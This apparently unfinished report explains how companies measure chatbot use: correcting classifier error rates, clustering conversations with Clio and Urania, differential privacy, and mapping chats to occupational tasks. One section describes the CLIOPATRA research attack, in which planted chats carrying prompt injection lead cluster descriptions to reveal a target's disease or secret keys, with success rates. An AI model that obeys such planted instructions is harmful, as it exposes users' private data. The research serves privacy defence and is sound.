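If researchers know how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can correct a published share without relabelling anything. For a yes-or-no category such as work, they need two numbers:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real work conversations that the classifier labels as work.
- **Specificity** is the share of other conversations that it correctly labels as not work.

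The observed share is made up of the work conversations that the classifier finds and the others that it wrongly includes:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this estimator to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose a classifier labels 45% of conversations as work, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80. Then:

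(0.45 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.25 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.38

Out of 1,000 conversations, about 385 are work, and the classifier correctly labels 327 of them. It also wrongly labels 123 of the other 615 as work, so it counts 450 work conversations in total.

The correction gets larger as the category gets smaller. At the same error rates, an observed 27% would mean a true share of only 11%, and an observed 20% could consist entirely of mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to allow for this when it used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In a human-labelled set, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The paper therefore set the corrected share to zero whenever GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. The same limit applies to rare categories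 of conversation, such as fraud.

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a human-labelled sample. If the 0.85 and 0.80 came from 150 conversations, 75 of them work-related, the 95% margin of error on the corrected share would be about 10 percentage points, so the true share could be from 29% to 48%. That range includes the uncorrected 45%, and labelling another million conversations by machine would not narrow it. Having people check 1,500 conversations instead of 150 would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

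The formula also divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a classifier that does little better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. Sensitivity and specificity also assume that the human labels are right. When people disagree so often that their κ is 0.13, their labels provide hardly any ground truth for the correction.

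### When a trend comes from the classifier

Companies often replace their models, and a new model may apply the same labelling prompt differently. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both matched tools for AI agents to tasks in O\*NET. They agreed on less than 70% of labels at the finer levels of the database.

Suppose the true share of work conversations stays at 38.5%, but the company switches to a better labelling model that raises specificity from 0.80 to 0.90. The observed share falls from 45% to 39%, and readers may conclude that people are using the chatbot less for work. Revising the prompt or adding an "unclear" option could have the same effect.

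To avoid this, a company can relabel its old conversations with the new model, as long as it still has the text. Users may have deleted their chats by then, so running both models on the same month of data before switching is safer. WildChat can also help, despite its unusual users, because its conversations don't change. If a new model labels more of them as work, the change of model caused the increase.

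Keeping the same classifier removes part of the problem. If its error rates also stay constant, the false positives cancel out when one share is subtracted from another. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the result:

observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

With the error rates in the example, a real rise of 10 percentage points would appear as a rise of only 6.5 points.

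A classifier's error rates can change even when the classifier doesn't, because people's conversations change. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of donated conversations labelled Expressing rose over three years from a few percent to a fifth or more. Suppose the model gave this label to a fifth of the conversations they checked by hand. Since 65% of those labels were wrong, it must have mislabelled about 14% of the conversations that weren't Expressing. At that rate, it would have labelled about 14% of the early conversations Expressing even if none of them were. It labelled only a few percent, so it probably mislabelled a smaller share of conversations then.

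One possible reason is that users now explain more of their circumstances when they ask for help. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 100 conversations labelled Expressing from each country, and nearly all contained a request for information, advice or a task. If such requests have become more personal, the model would mislabel more of them as Expressing, and these extra errors would account for part of the reported rise. Checking the labels on early and late conversations separately would show how large that part is.

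## Grouping conversations by topic without reading them

A classifier can count only the categories someone has already defined. To find out what else people do with a chatbot, analysts can have software group similar conversations first and name the groups afterwards. Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights, works this way. Its code is not public, but Tamkin and colleagues published its prompts and most of its settings. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper on summarising chats privately, describes a simplified version built from that information.

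### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a sample of conversations and a list of questions, called facets, to answer about each one. Ordinary code can answer some of them, such as how many turns a conversation had. Claude answers the rest, sometimes with a label or a number and sometimes in free text. For the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", Claude writes at most two sentences, always in English, and leaves out names and other identifying details. Clio counts the labels and numbers, so only the free-text answers need clustering.

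Suppose this step produces six summaries, the first of them from the furniture shop owner. An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. Clio's embeddings have 768 numbers each, but two are enough for an invented example:

| Summary | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A. Draft a reply to a customer whose table arrived cracked | 8 | 6 |
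| B. Answer a hotel guest's complaint about noise | 9 | 6 |
| C. Write a complaint to an airline about lost luggage | 8 | 9 |
| D. Make a complaint about a faulty washing machine firmer | 9 | 9 |
| E. Suggest a marinade for tofu | 1 | 1 |
| F. Plan a week of vegetarian dinners | 3 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues explain that embedding a summary rather than the whole conversation groups chats that have the same content but a different structure. The grouping also depends on the facet's question. If Claude had described each user's prompting style instead, the shop owner might have been grouped with the tofu cook because both write short requests.

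Clio then groups the embeddings with an algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm picks k starting points as centres. It assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. With k = 2, the four summaries about complaints form one cluster and the two about food form the other. With k = 3, the algorithm can also separate people who answer complaints from people who make them.

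Anthropic does not publish its values of k, because they could show abusers how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it appeared as a separate cluster. Liu and colleagues aimed for about 150 conversations per cluster. At that size, a million conversations would produce about 6,700 clusters.

### Naming and arranging the clusters

To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 random summaries from inside it and the 50 closest summaries from outside it. If Claude read only the inside summaries, it might choose a name like "Handle complaints", which could describe the outside summaries just as well. Reading both sets should lead it to a narrower name, such as "Reply to customer complaints". Claude also writes a two-sentence description of the cluster. As one of several privacy measures, Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations.

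Nobody wants to read thousands of cluster names, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy:

1. It embeds the names and descriptions and divides the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, since the full list may not fit into one prompt.
2. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, then merges duplicates across neighbourhoods.
3. Claude assigns every cluster to one of these categories and renames each category to fit what it now contains.

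Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough. The number of clusters shrinks by roughly the same factor each time:

ratio between levels = (top-level clusters ÷ base clusters)^(1 ÷ (number of levels − 1))

With 1,000 base clusters, ten top-level clusters and three levels, the ratio between successive levels is (10 ÷ 1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 clusters.

The top level can become too broad to be useful. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, it put one user's philosophical question about things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" and another user's request to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

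Anthropic's analysts can browse the clusters as a tree or on a two-dimensional map. They can colour the map by another facet, for example to see where Spanish is most common. Outside researchers get tables of cluster sizes, descriptions and breakdowns by the other facets. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford paper, uses 185 such clusters of user requests, grouped under nine top-level headings. The sample contained almost 250,000 conversations, an average of roughly 1,350 per cluster, so many unusual uses are probably hidden inside larger groups.

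### What fixed categories miss

*How People Use ChatGPT*, the study of donated chats, sorted the same conversations using both OpenAI's categories and clustering software. OpenAI's categories are coarse so that they stay stable across hundreds of millions of chats, and "Seeking Information" covered everything from interpreting symptoms to celebrity trivia. The clustering software found between 36 and 53 topics in each of the four countries, covering 91% to 95% of conversations. It left the rest unassigned, whereas k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, even if it fits badly.

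On Claude.ai, Tamkin and colleagues found clusters of conversations in which people wanted help interpreting dreams, modelling traffic flow or running a tabletop role-playing game. A researcher writing a list of categories beforehand probably wouldn't think to include these. The breakdowns by language also showed differences that nobody had specified in advance, such as more discussion of elder care in Japanese and Chinese conversations. Anthropic also used clustering to find the search-engine spam network.

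However, a behaviour forms its own cluster only if it is common enough. A single extremely dangerous conversation would disappear into a larger group, so the lack of a cluster for a behaviour doesn't prove that nobody is doing it.

### Accuracy and cost

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. They chose 20 broad topics, and Claude divided each into narrower subjects and wrote the conversations in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of the conversations under the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Clio may be less accurate on conversations with real Georgian users, since Claude wrote the ones in the test.

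This test was easier than Clio's normal task. Clio formed the small clusters by itself, but then only had to match each one to one of the 20 correct topics supplied by the researchers. When it also had to create the top-level categories, the results were mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into a category that also covered troubleshooting technology. The test was also easier because each synthetic conversation was written to fit one subject, whereas real users change subject.

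On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which may also have lowered the quality of the synthetic conversations. The 94% figure therefore overstates the accuracy to expect in a study of misuse.

Staff also checked Claude's summaries of real conversations and found them accurate for 93 of 100 random conversations and 98 of 100 that safety systems had flagged. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out requests from long conversations on several subjects. Staff also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that on average about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. For instance, a request to analyse a stock might be grouped with business case studies. If the two kinds of error are independent, at least one affects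 about 10% of ordinary conversations (1 − 0.93 × 0.97).

All of these tests evaluated clustering by topic. In its 2026 guidance, Anthropic warns researchers not to cite the results in support of clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which it had not validated. A conversation's topic is easier to identify than a user's frustration. The tests used 2024 models, which Anthropic planned to keep upgrading, so later runs may be more accurate.

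Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices: $45 for summarising them, $3.75 for naming the clusters and $0.06 for building the hierarchy. The estimate assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens and that each is summarised once. At the same prices, processing conversations ten times as long would cost about $274, which is still very little for a research project.

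### Why two runs disagree

Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. One reason is that k-means depends on its starting points. In the invented example with k = 3, if the algorithm starts from A, C and E, it separates replies, complaints and food. If it starts from A, E and F, it keeps all four summaries about complaints together and puts the tofu marinade and the vegetarian dinners in separate clusters. The algorithm stops there because every summary is already nearest to its own centre, even though the squared distances to the centres add up to 10 instead of 3.

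Analysts can run k-means from several starting points and keep the tightest grouping. This helps less when there are no natural boundaries between groups, and Tamkin and colleagues describe the range of conversations as continuous. Claude may also word its summaries differently from one run to the next, which changes the embeddings that k-means groups.

*TriTopic* (2026), a paper on grouping texts, used the adjusted Rand index to measure how much the results of standard methods vary between runs. The index is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Standard methods often scored only about 0.72.

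Language models that group texts directly can be unstable too. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly asked models the same questions about the same customer feedback, such as what the main complaints were. They compared the lists of themes from each pair of runs:

theme churn = 1 − (2 × matching themes) ÷ (themes in one run + themes in the other)

Two lists of five themes with two in common have a churn of 0.6. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 pieces of feedback, the average churn was 0.765. When the model queried labels already stored under fixed themes, churn fell to 0.104, and the counts for matching themes never changed. Constant counts are unsurprising when the labels are stored, and Bagal and colleagues point out that a system can repeat the same wrong answer. Still, a company needs stable categories to compare one month with the next.

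Unstable boundaries also make cluster sizes misleading. If Claude describes replies to complaints in two ways, they may form two clusters, each ranked lower than a single combined cluster would be. Conversely, one cluster may contain several small topics. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities.

Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If the shop owner gets her reply and then asks about sales tax in the same chat, one of the two requests will probably go uncounted. Topics that people tend to raise as an afterthought will therefore look rarer than they are.

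### Names that describe the worst cases

Anthropic says Clio's cluster names sometimes "assume the worst". The prompts for building the hierarchy include the line "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". This is useful for a safety team, which would rather investigate a harmless cluster than miss a dangerous one. But a researcher who uses the same names to describe ordinary users will make those users look worse than they are.

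Claude also tends to find fault when asked for a judgment, which adds to the problem. Anthropic gives the examples of legal guidance described as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats described as "overconfidence". The summaries can also overrepresent harmful requests, because when Claude left requests out of a long conversation's summary, it typically kept the more harmful ones.

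Suppose 1,000 people ask about tenancy law, and in 50 cases Claude gives risky advice without suggesting a lawyer. A cluster called "Provide uncredentialed legal advice" could contain all 1,000 conversations, and a reader who took its size as the number of risky answers would overestimate that number by a factor of 20. Outside researchers can't open the conversations to check.

### Choosing between clusters and a classifier

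Clusters are best for finding out what is in the data, while fixed categories are best for measuring how common it is. The Stanford study used both, grouping requests by topic with Clio and having Claude rate the stakes of each task on a fixed four-level scale. About 24% of conversations in the legal and financial cluster were rated high-stakes, compared with 12% overall. The exact boundary of the cluster is uncertain, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from a few misplaced conversations.

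Their figures on how users recover from problems are less reliable. Claude described in free text what each user did after a problem, Clio clustered the descriptions, and the researchers sorted the clusters by hand into active and passive responses. They report active responses in 78.7% of the conversations where something had gone wrong. But if a cluster contains both kinds of response, they all get the same label. Anthropic's accuracy tests also did not cover questions about behaviour.

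Fixed categories need checking as well. The Stanford researchers tested each question on ten WildChat conversations and revised the prompts until agreement with their own labels rose from 56% to 100%. A classifier that is right three-quarters of the time would label all ten correctly about 6% of the time, and more often after researchers had adjusted its prompt to fit those same ten conversations.

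Researchers can also turn clusters into categories, much as Counts and colleagues did with WildChat. Once the categories are fixed, a classifier should use them to label a new sample of conversations. If the categories include "other", researchers can cluster only the conversations with that label every few months to look for new uses.

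## Protecting the people in the data

Suppose the furniture shop owner had told the chatbot that she could refund only half the price because her shop was close to bankruptcy. Even if nobody publishes her chat, a cluster description that mentions a failing furniture shop in a small town could give her away. Anthropic has written a threat model for the usage data it shares, which sets out what an attacker might want and be able to do. It covers four harms:

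- **Identity linkage:** showing that a named person used Claude to discuss something, such as their bankruptcy.
- **Attribute disclosure:** learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness, even if the data never state it directly.
- **Small-group disclosure:** learning something sensitive about the members of a small, recognisable group, such as a local religious congregation.
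- **Organisational disclosure:** connecting a recognisable organisation to something it has not made public, such as a planned product.

An attacker can do harm without narrowing a cluster down to one person. Anthropic considers it much worse to identify twenty real people as the possible members of a cluster about ending a relationship than of one about swimming. It does not consider it harmful to reveal facts about very large groups. For example, revealing that some Claude users are looking for jobs does not show which ones.

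### Clio's four layers

Tamkin and colleagues built four protections into Clio:

1. The prompt for summarising a conversation tells Claude to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster below an aggregation threshold, which is a minimum number of both accounts and conversations. Without the minimum for accounts, one person with many similar chats could fill a whole cluster.
3. The prompt for naming and describing a cluster again tells Claude to leave out private information.
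4. Claude rates how private each description is on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the clusters that fail this audit.

On this scale, a request for a jingle for a named startup gets a 2 because it identifies a specific organisation. An email inviting relatives to visit the writer in Springfield, Ohio, gets a 3 because it narrows the writer down to several thousand people. Only texts rated 1 or 2 count as containing private information.

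Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

These results depend on the auditor's accuracy. The researchers tested it on 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which they had edited to include invented private details, and it was right 98% of the time. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts, mistakes alone could account for the 1.5% of summaries it flagged. But if the auditor misses some kinds of private information, all the figures are too low. The 5,000 conversations also came from ordinary users, who weren't trying to make Clio leak anything.

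### An attack with planted conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what an attacker could do. Their attacker wants to find out which disease a particular person has mentioned to a chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of possible diseases. They also know which models Clio uses and the minimum size of a published cluster. They can open accounts, chat with Claude and read the published cluster descriptions, but have no access to Anthropic's systems.

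The attacker submits chats designed to end up in the same cluster as the target's. If this works, the target's conversation may be the only genuine one in the cluster, so the aggregation threshold no longer hides it. The planted chats also contain instructions meant to make the model reveal the disease when it describes the cluster. Hiding instructions in text that a model will process is called prompt injection.

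Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system or real patients. They generated 100 realistic medical chats and added them, one at a time, to 1,000 WildChat conversations. They also built versions of the copy that used other companies' models.

The attack worked best with Qwen, a family of open-weight models. With Qwen, the attack produced an answer for 65 of the 100 targets, and 98.4% of those answers were correct. With Claude models, which Clio uses, it produced an answer for 17 targets and was right every time. A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone would have got only four of those 17 right. The attacker knows when the attack has failed, so they can trust the answers it gives.

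The attack succeeded much less often as the dataset grew. In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms, the copy that used Claude models revealed the disease of 26 targets when the dataset had 1,000 conversations, 8 when it had 10,000, and 2 when it had 100,000. Anthropic's published studies use samples of about 250,000 to a million conversations, so the success rate would probably be even lower.

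Random sampling makes it harder to attack a chosen person. Suppose Anthropic samples one in every 1,000 conversations and requires at least 50 per cluster. The attacker would have to submit about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat would still have only a one-in-1,000 chance of being included. The real system also requires a minimum number of accounts, while the copy of Clio enforced only a minimum number of conversations. An attack on a particular person therefore looks impractical when the sample is a small share of all traffic. It would be easier if a company analysed every conversation on a small product.

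The experiments also exposed weaknesses in two of the layers that don't depend on the size of the dataset. Before any attack, the summaries written by Claude Haiku 3 still contained the disease for 49% of the targets and the gender for 53%. Across all the model families, the attacker learned a disease from 163 cluster descriptions, and the auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score, and its explanations cited the absence of names.

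This is partly defensible by Clio's scale, since thousands of people may share an age, a gender and a symptom. But an attacker who already knows all three about a neighbour doesn't need a name to recognise them. So the lack of flagged clusters in the test on 5,000 conversations is weak evidence that the descriptions were safe from such an attacker.

Organisations are at risk too. Annamalai and colleagues adapted the attack to chats in which a user asks for help building an app and includes a secret key that gives access to an online service. With Claude models, they recovered the key from 56 of 100 chats. These chats were unusually easy targets because they included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly.

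### Anthropic's reply and the outside audit

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the vulnerability, Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack would be but acknowledged the overall risk. It said it was exploring better filters for private details and tighter restrictions on access to Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic published the clusters from its pilot with three outside research groups. Before publishing, it asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the clusters. The testers had two weeks, the threat model and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if needed, but they could not identify anyone.

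They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to that tool. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording.

The audit did not test planted conversations, because Anthropic had judged that route "far out of proportion to the reward". The company publishes a study's sampling dates only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The chats would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough cluster and pass both automated and human review.

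Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users reportedly already send Claude very large numbers of conversations. Human review may not help much either. With Claude models, a version of the attack disguised so that its cluster descriptions looked like an ordinary topic still revealed the disease of 25 targets, compared with 26 for the undisguised version.

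The Imperial College result is good evidence that a capable outsider can't identify people just by reading the published clusters. No one has yet tested whether planted chats could succeed on the real system. Anthropic could test this by letting testers plant chats during a trial study and measuring how many reach the final clusters.

### What removing names leaves behind

Clio has Claude paraphrase conversations, which avoids the simplest kind of leak. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured how often that leak occurred when software described clusters by quoting from them. Mehta generated 3,000 conversations and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other distinctive strings in about 60% of them. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had at least one in their description.

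Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and ran software that deletes text in recognisable formats, such as email addresses. No planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. Mehta only tried the two defences together, so the test doesn't show which was responsible. The software was set up to recognise strings like the planted ones, and it would probably miss a description such as "the only vet in the village".

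People can also reveal personal details without stating them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which users explicitly described their own demographics, then asked a language model to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. On F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

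Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that people who wrote about technical subjects were men, and it misclassified half of the women. It also misidentified about half of the Pakistani users, often as American or British, and did not get the age bracket right for anyone aged 45 or over. Wrong inferences, like correct ones, can therefore harm people, for instance if an advertiser acts on them.

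These results matter most for companies and researchers who share full histories after deleting names. Readers of Clio's clusters have much less information for identifying people, because they see no messages and can't tell which conversations came from the same user.

### Differential privacy

Clio's summaries and audit protect privacy only if a model correctly identifies private information. Exact counts can also reveal more than intended. In Anthropic's example, user frustration is reported as "low" in 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations and "medium" in 29%. If the only other category is "high", readers can work out that it contains exactly one conversation, even though Anthropic has hidden that number for being too small.

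Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any published result. It requires randomness, usually in the form of noise added to the results. Liu and colleagues use the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

M is the whole procedure that turns data into published results, D and D′ are datasets that differ by one conversation, and E is any set of possible results. ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of a result. If ε is 0.1, including the shop owner's chat can make any result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. δ (delta) allows the probability to exceed that limit by a small amount, and can be zero.

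Suppose 60 conversations mention bankruptcy, including hers. Before publishing the count, the company adds a random whole number z, which it draws with this probability:

probability of z = (1 − e^−ε) ÷ (1 + e^−ε) × e^(−ε|z|)

With ε = 1, the random noise has a 46.2% chance of leaving the count unchanged, a 17.0% chance of raising it by one and a 17.0% chance of lowering it by one. Larger changes are increasingly unlikely. The table compares the chances of three published counts with and without one person's conversation.

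| Published count | Chance if her chat is included (true count 60) | Chance if it is not (true count 59) |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 60 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 61 | 17.0% | 6.3% |

In every row, one chance is about 2.7 times the other, which is the most that ε = 1 allows. Someone who knows about the other 59 conversations and sees a published count of 60 still can't be sure that hers is in the data.

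Stronger privacy requires more noise. With ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so a true count of 60 could easily be published as 46 or 74. The same noise would make no practical difference to a count of 60,000.

When a company publishes more than one result from the same conversations, each one weakens the privacy guarantee further, and the values of ε add up to a total called the privacy budget. Further processing of a private result doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't go back to the conversations. A language model can therefore write about private counts any number of times.

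### How Urania works

Urania, the system from Google, uses these properties to produce cluster descriptions like Clio's. Liu and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Urania summarises and embeds each conversation, as Clio does.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres, and Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
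4. A language model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and chooses up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords.
5. A language model describes the cluster using only those keywords.

The shop owner's conversation might contribute "customer", "complaint" and "refund". Since the model in the last step never receives her chat or its summary, no hidden instruction can make it repeat details from them. At most, a keyword can leak, and the noise makes it uncertain whether anyone's conversation contained it.

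The main drawback of Urania's privacy protection is that its clusters cover fewer topics. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a version without privacy protection on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection of chats, and measured what share of the unprotected version's topics Urania also found. Coverage fell from 72.3% at the loosest privacy setting to 7.8% at the strictest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. With no noise added, coverage was 90.7%.

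Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak privacy guarantee. Its total privacy budget is ε = 5, with 2 for the clustering and 1 each for the cluster sizes, the keyword counts and the choice of the keyword list. Including one conversation could therefore make a result up to 148 times as likely.

When Liu and colleagues had a language model compare descriptions from the two systems, it chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This comparison provides little information about the missing topics. When the model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

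A weak formal guarantee can still make an attack less accurate. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with an ε of 25, far higher than they would recommend. With Claude models, 48% of the attack's answers were correct, compared with 100% on Clio, because noise sometimes put the wrong disease in a description. With an ε of 50, however, 65% were correct with Claude models and 100% with Qwen.

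Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. The total privacy budget was at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a given result no more than about 4% more likely. The paper still reported more than 800 clusters, including restaurant menus and floor plans.

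Random sampling helps make such a small budget possible, because any given conversation probably isn't in the data at all. If a company samples 1% of conversations at random and keeps secret which ones, a procedure with ε = 1.6 has an effective ε of about 0.04:

ln(1 + 0.01 × (e^1.6 − 1)) ≈ 0.04

The large sample also helps, since the same noise matters less in a cluster of thousands of conversations. Even so, Tucker-Ray and colleagues found that noise kept them from precisely comparing how people worded their requests in different categories. They also couldn't check the labels by reading conversations, and they describe their results as directional.

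Both studies protect single conversations, although many people have hundreds. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that Urania's guarantee for a user weakens with every conversation that user contributes. At ε = 0.04 per conversation, someone with 100 conversations has a guarantee of only ε = 4, which means that including their conversations could make a result up to 55 times as likely.

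Razeghi's alternative caps each user's total contribution before adding noise, so someone with 1,000 chats can't affect the results more than the cap allows. The method counts concepts from a list fixed in advance, so results are comparable from month to month, but it can't discover new topics.

### Linking chats to jobs

To find out which workers use ChatGPT, OpenAI had to link chats to information about users' employment, and the combined data is more revealing than either source alone. For its 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, the company used software to remove identifying details from the messages before a language model labelled them.

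The researchers used a data clean room to analyse employment. According to a summary by Harvard, an outside vendor held the data, and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned totals. UNU says results were available only for groups of at least 100 users. These results were enough to show that educated people in highly paid professional jobs were more likely to use ChatGPT for work.

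A sample of 50,000 users matched to their jobs would be too small to answer many narrow questions. If a company divided them among 20 occupations and 50 US states, the average group would have only 50 people, so most groups would be too small to report. Researchers could combine states or occupations, but then they would lose the differences they were looking for.

A minimum group size doesn't prevent every leak. If one query covers 101 users and another covers all but one of them, subtracting the results reveals the missing person's answer. Someone reviewing queries in advance can reject such a pair if they notice it. Annamalai and colleagues argue that an attacker could use fake accounts to push a small group above 100, though they haven't tested this on OpenAI's system.

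### What the protections hide

Aggregation thresholds hide more than their size suggests, because they apply to a sample rather than to all conversations. If Clio samples 250,000 conversations and requires at least 50 per cluster, a use needs to make up about 0.02% of conversations to get its own cluster. Out of 100 million conversations, a use that occurred 15,000 times would usually be missing or merged into a broader cluster. Raising the minimum to 200, in line with Anthropic's plan for larger thresholds, would hide most uses with fewer than 80,000 conversations. A larger sample would reveal some of them.

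The losses are uneven. Rare diseases, small occupations and less common languages are more likely to fall below a threshold, and noise distorts small counts most. When Liu and colleagues moved from Urania's loosest privacy setting to the next one, the number of clusters fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. They suspect that private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which.

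Cautious descriptions also remove detail about public figures and organisations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may miss some clusters about them. For example, a sudden wave of chats about one company's product recall might appear only as "Help with consumer problems".

Researchers also lose the ability to follow people over time. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, which makes it harder for an attacker to combine results. It says it would reconsider its threat model if it ever supported research that tracks users. Tucker-Ray and colleagues had no information connecting one user's conversations, so they couldn't tell whether people got better at requesting images.

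Because some of the rarest patterns are also the most dangerous, Anthropic's safety team turns off the aggregation thresholds and the cluster audit when it uses Clio to look for abuse. Only a few authorised staff can see the results.

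## Matching conversations to occupational tasks

Most studies match conversations to occupations through O\*NET, which describes work at several levels of detail. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, a Microsoft study of the Copilot chatbot, give these counts:

| Level | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | About 1,000 | Customer service representatives |
| Tasks, written for particular occupations | About 19,000 | Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies |
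| Detailed work activities | About 2,000 | Troubleshoot issues with computer applications or systems |
| Intermediate work activities | 332 | Edit written materials or documents |
| Generalized work activities | 41 | Getting information |

Matching a conversation to a task directly identifies the occupations that list that task. Many occupations share each work activity, so activities are better for studying what AI does across jobs than for identifying a particular job.

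### Searching the task list

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first paper of Anthropic's Economic Index, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched a million Claude.ai conversations to occupational tasks. The full task list was too long for Claude to read at once, so they arranged it into a tree, using the same procedure that Clio uses for its clusters. The tree has 12 categories at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom.

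Claude first decides whether a conversation is relevant to any occupation. If it is, Claude picks one of the 12 top categories, then one of the middle categories inside it, then one task. For the furniture shop owner, that might mean business operations, then customer service, then a task about resolving complaints. Claude considers about 93 options on average (12 + 40 + 41) instead of 19,530.

The drawback is that Claude can't correct a wrong choice near the top of the tree. Anthropic's reviewers checked 150 conversations and found the label acceptable for 95.3% at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the task level. With so few conversations, the task-level figure could be from about 80% to 92%. Some categories are also harder than others. *How are AI agents used?* classifies software tools with a similar tree, whose middle categories held between 12 and 142 tasks each.

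When several occupations share a task, Handa and colleagues divide the task's conversations equally among them. If three occupations share a task with 300 conversations, each gets 100, even if one employs far more people than the other two.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a different search on WildChat. It finds three candidate tasks by comparing embeddings, then has a model filter them, with instructions to be "INCLUSIVE" and reject only tasks with no conceivable connection to the conversation. The instructions give the example of someone calculating a chemical equilibrium constant, which should match a task about calculating amounts of chemicals. This avoids missing real matches, but a chemistry student's homework can then count as a chemical worker's task.

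### What the user wants and what the AI does

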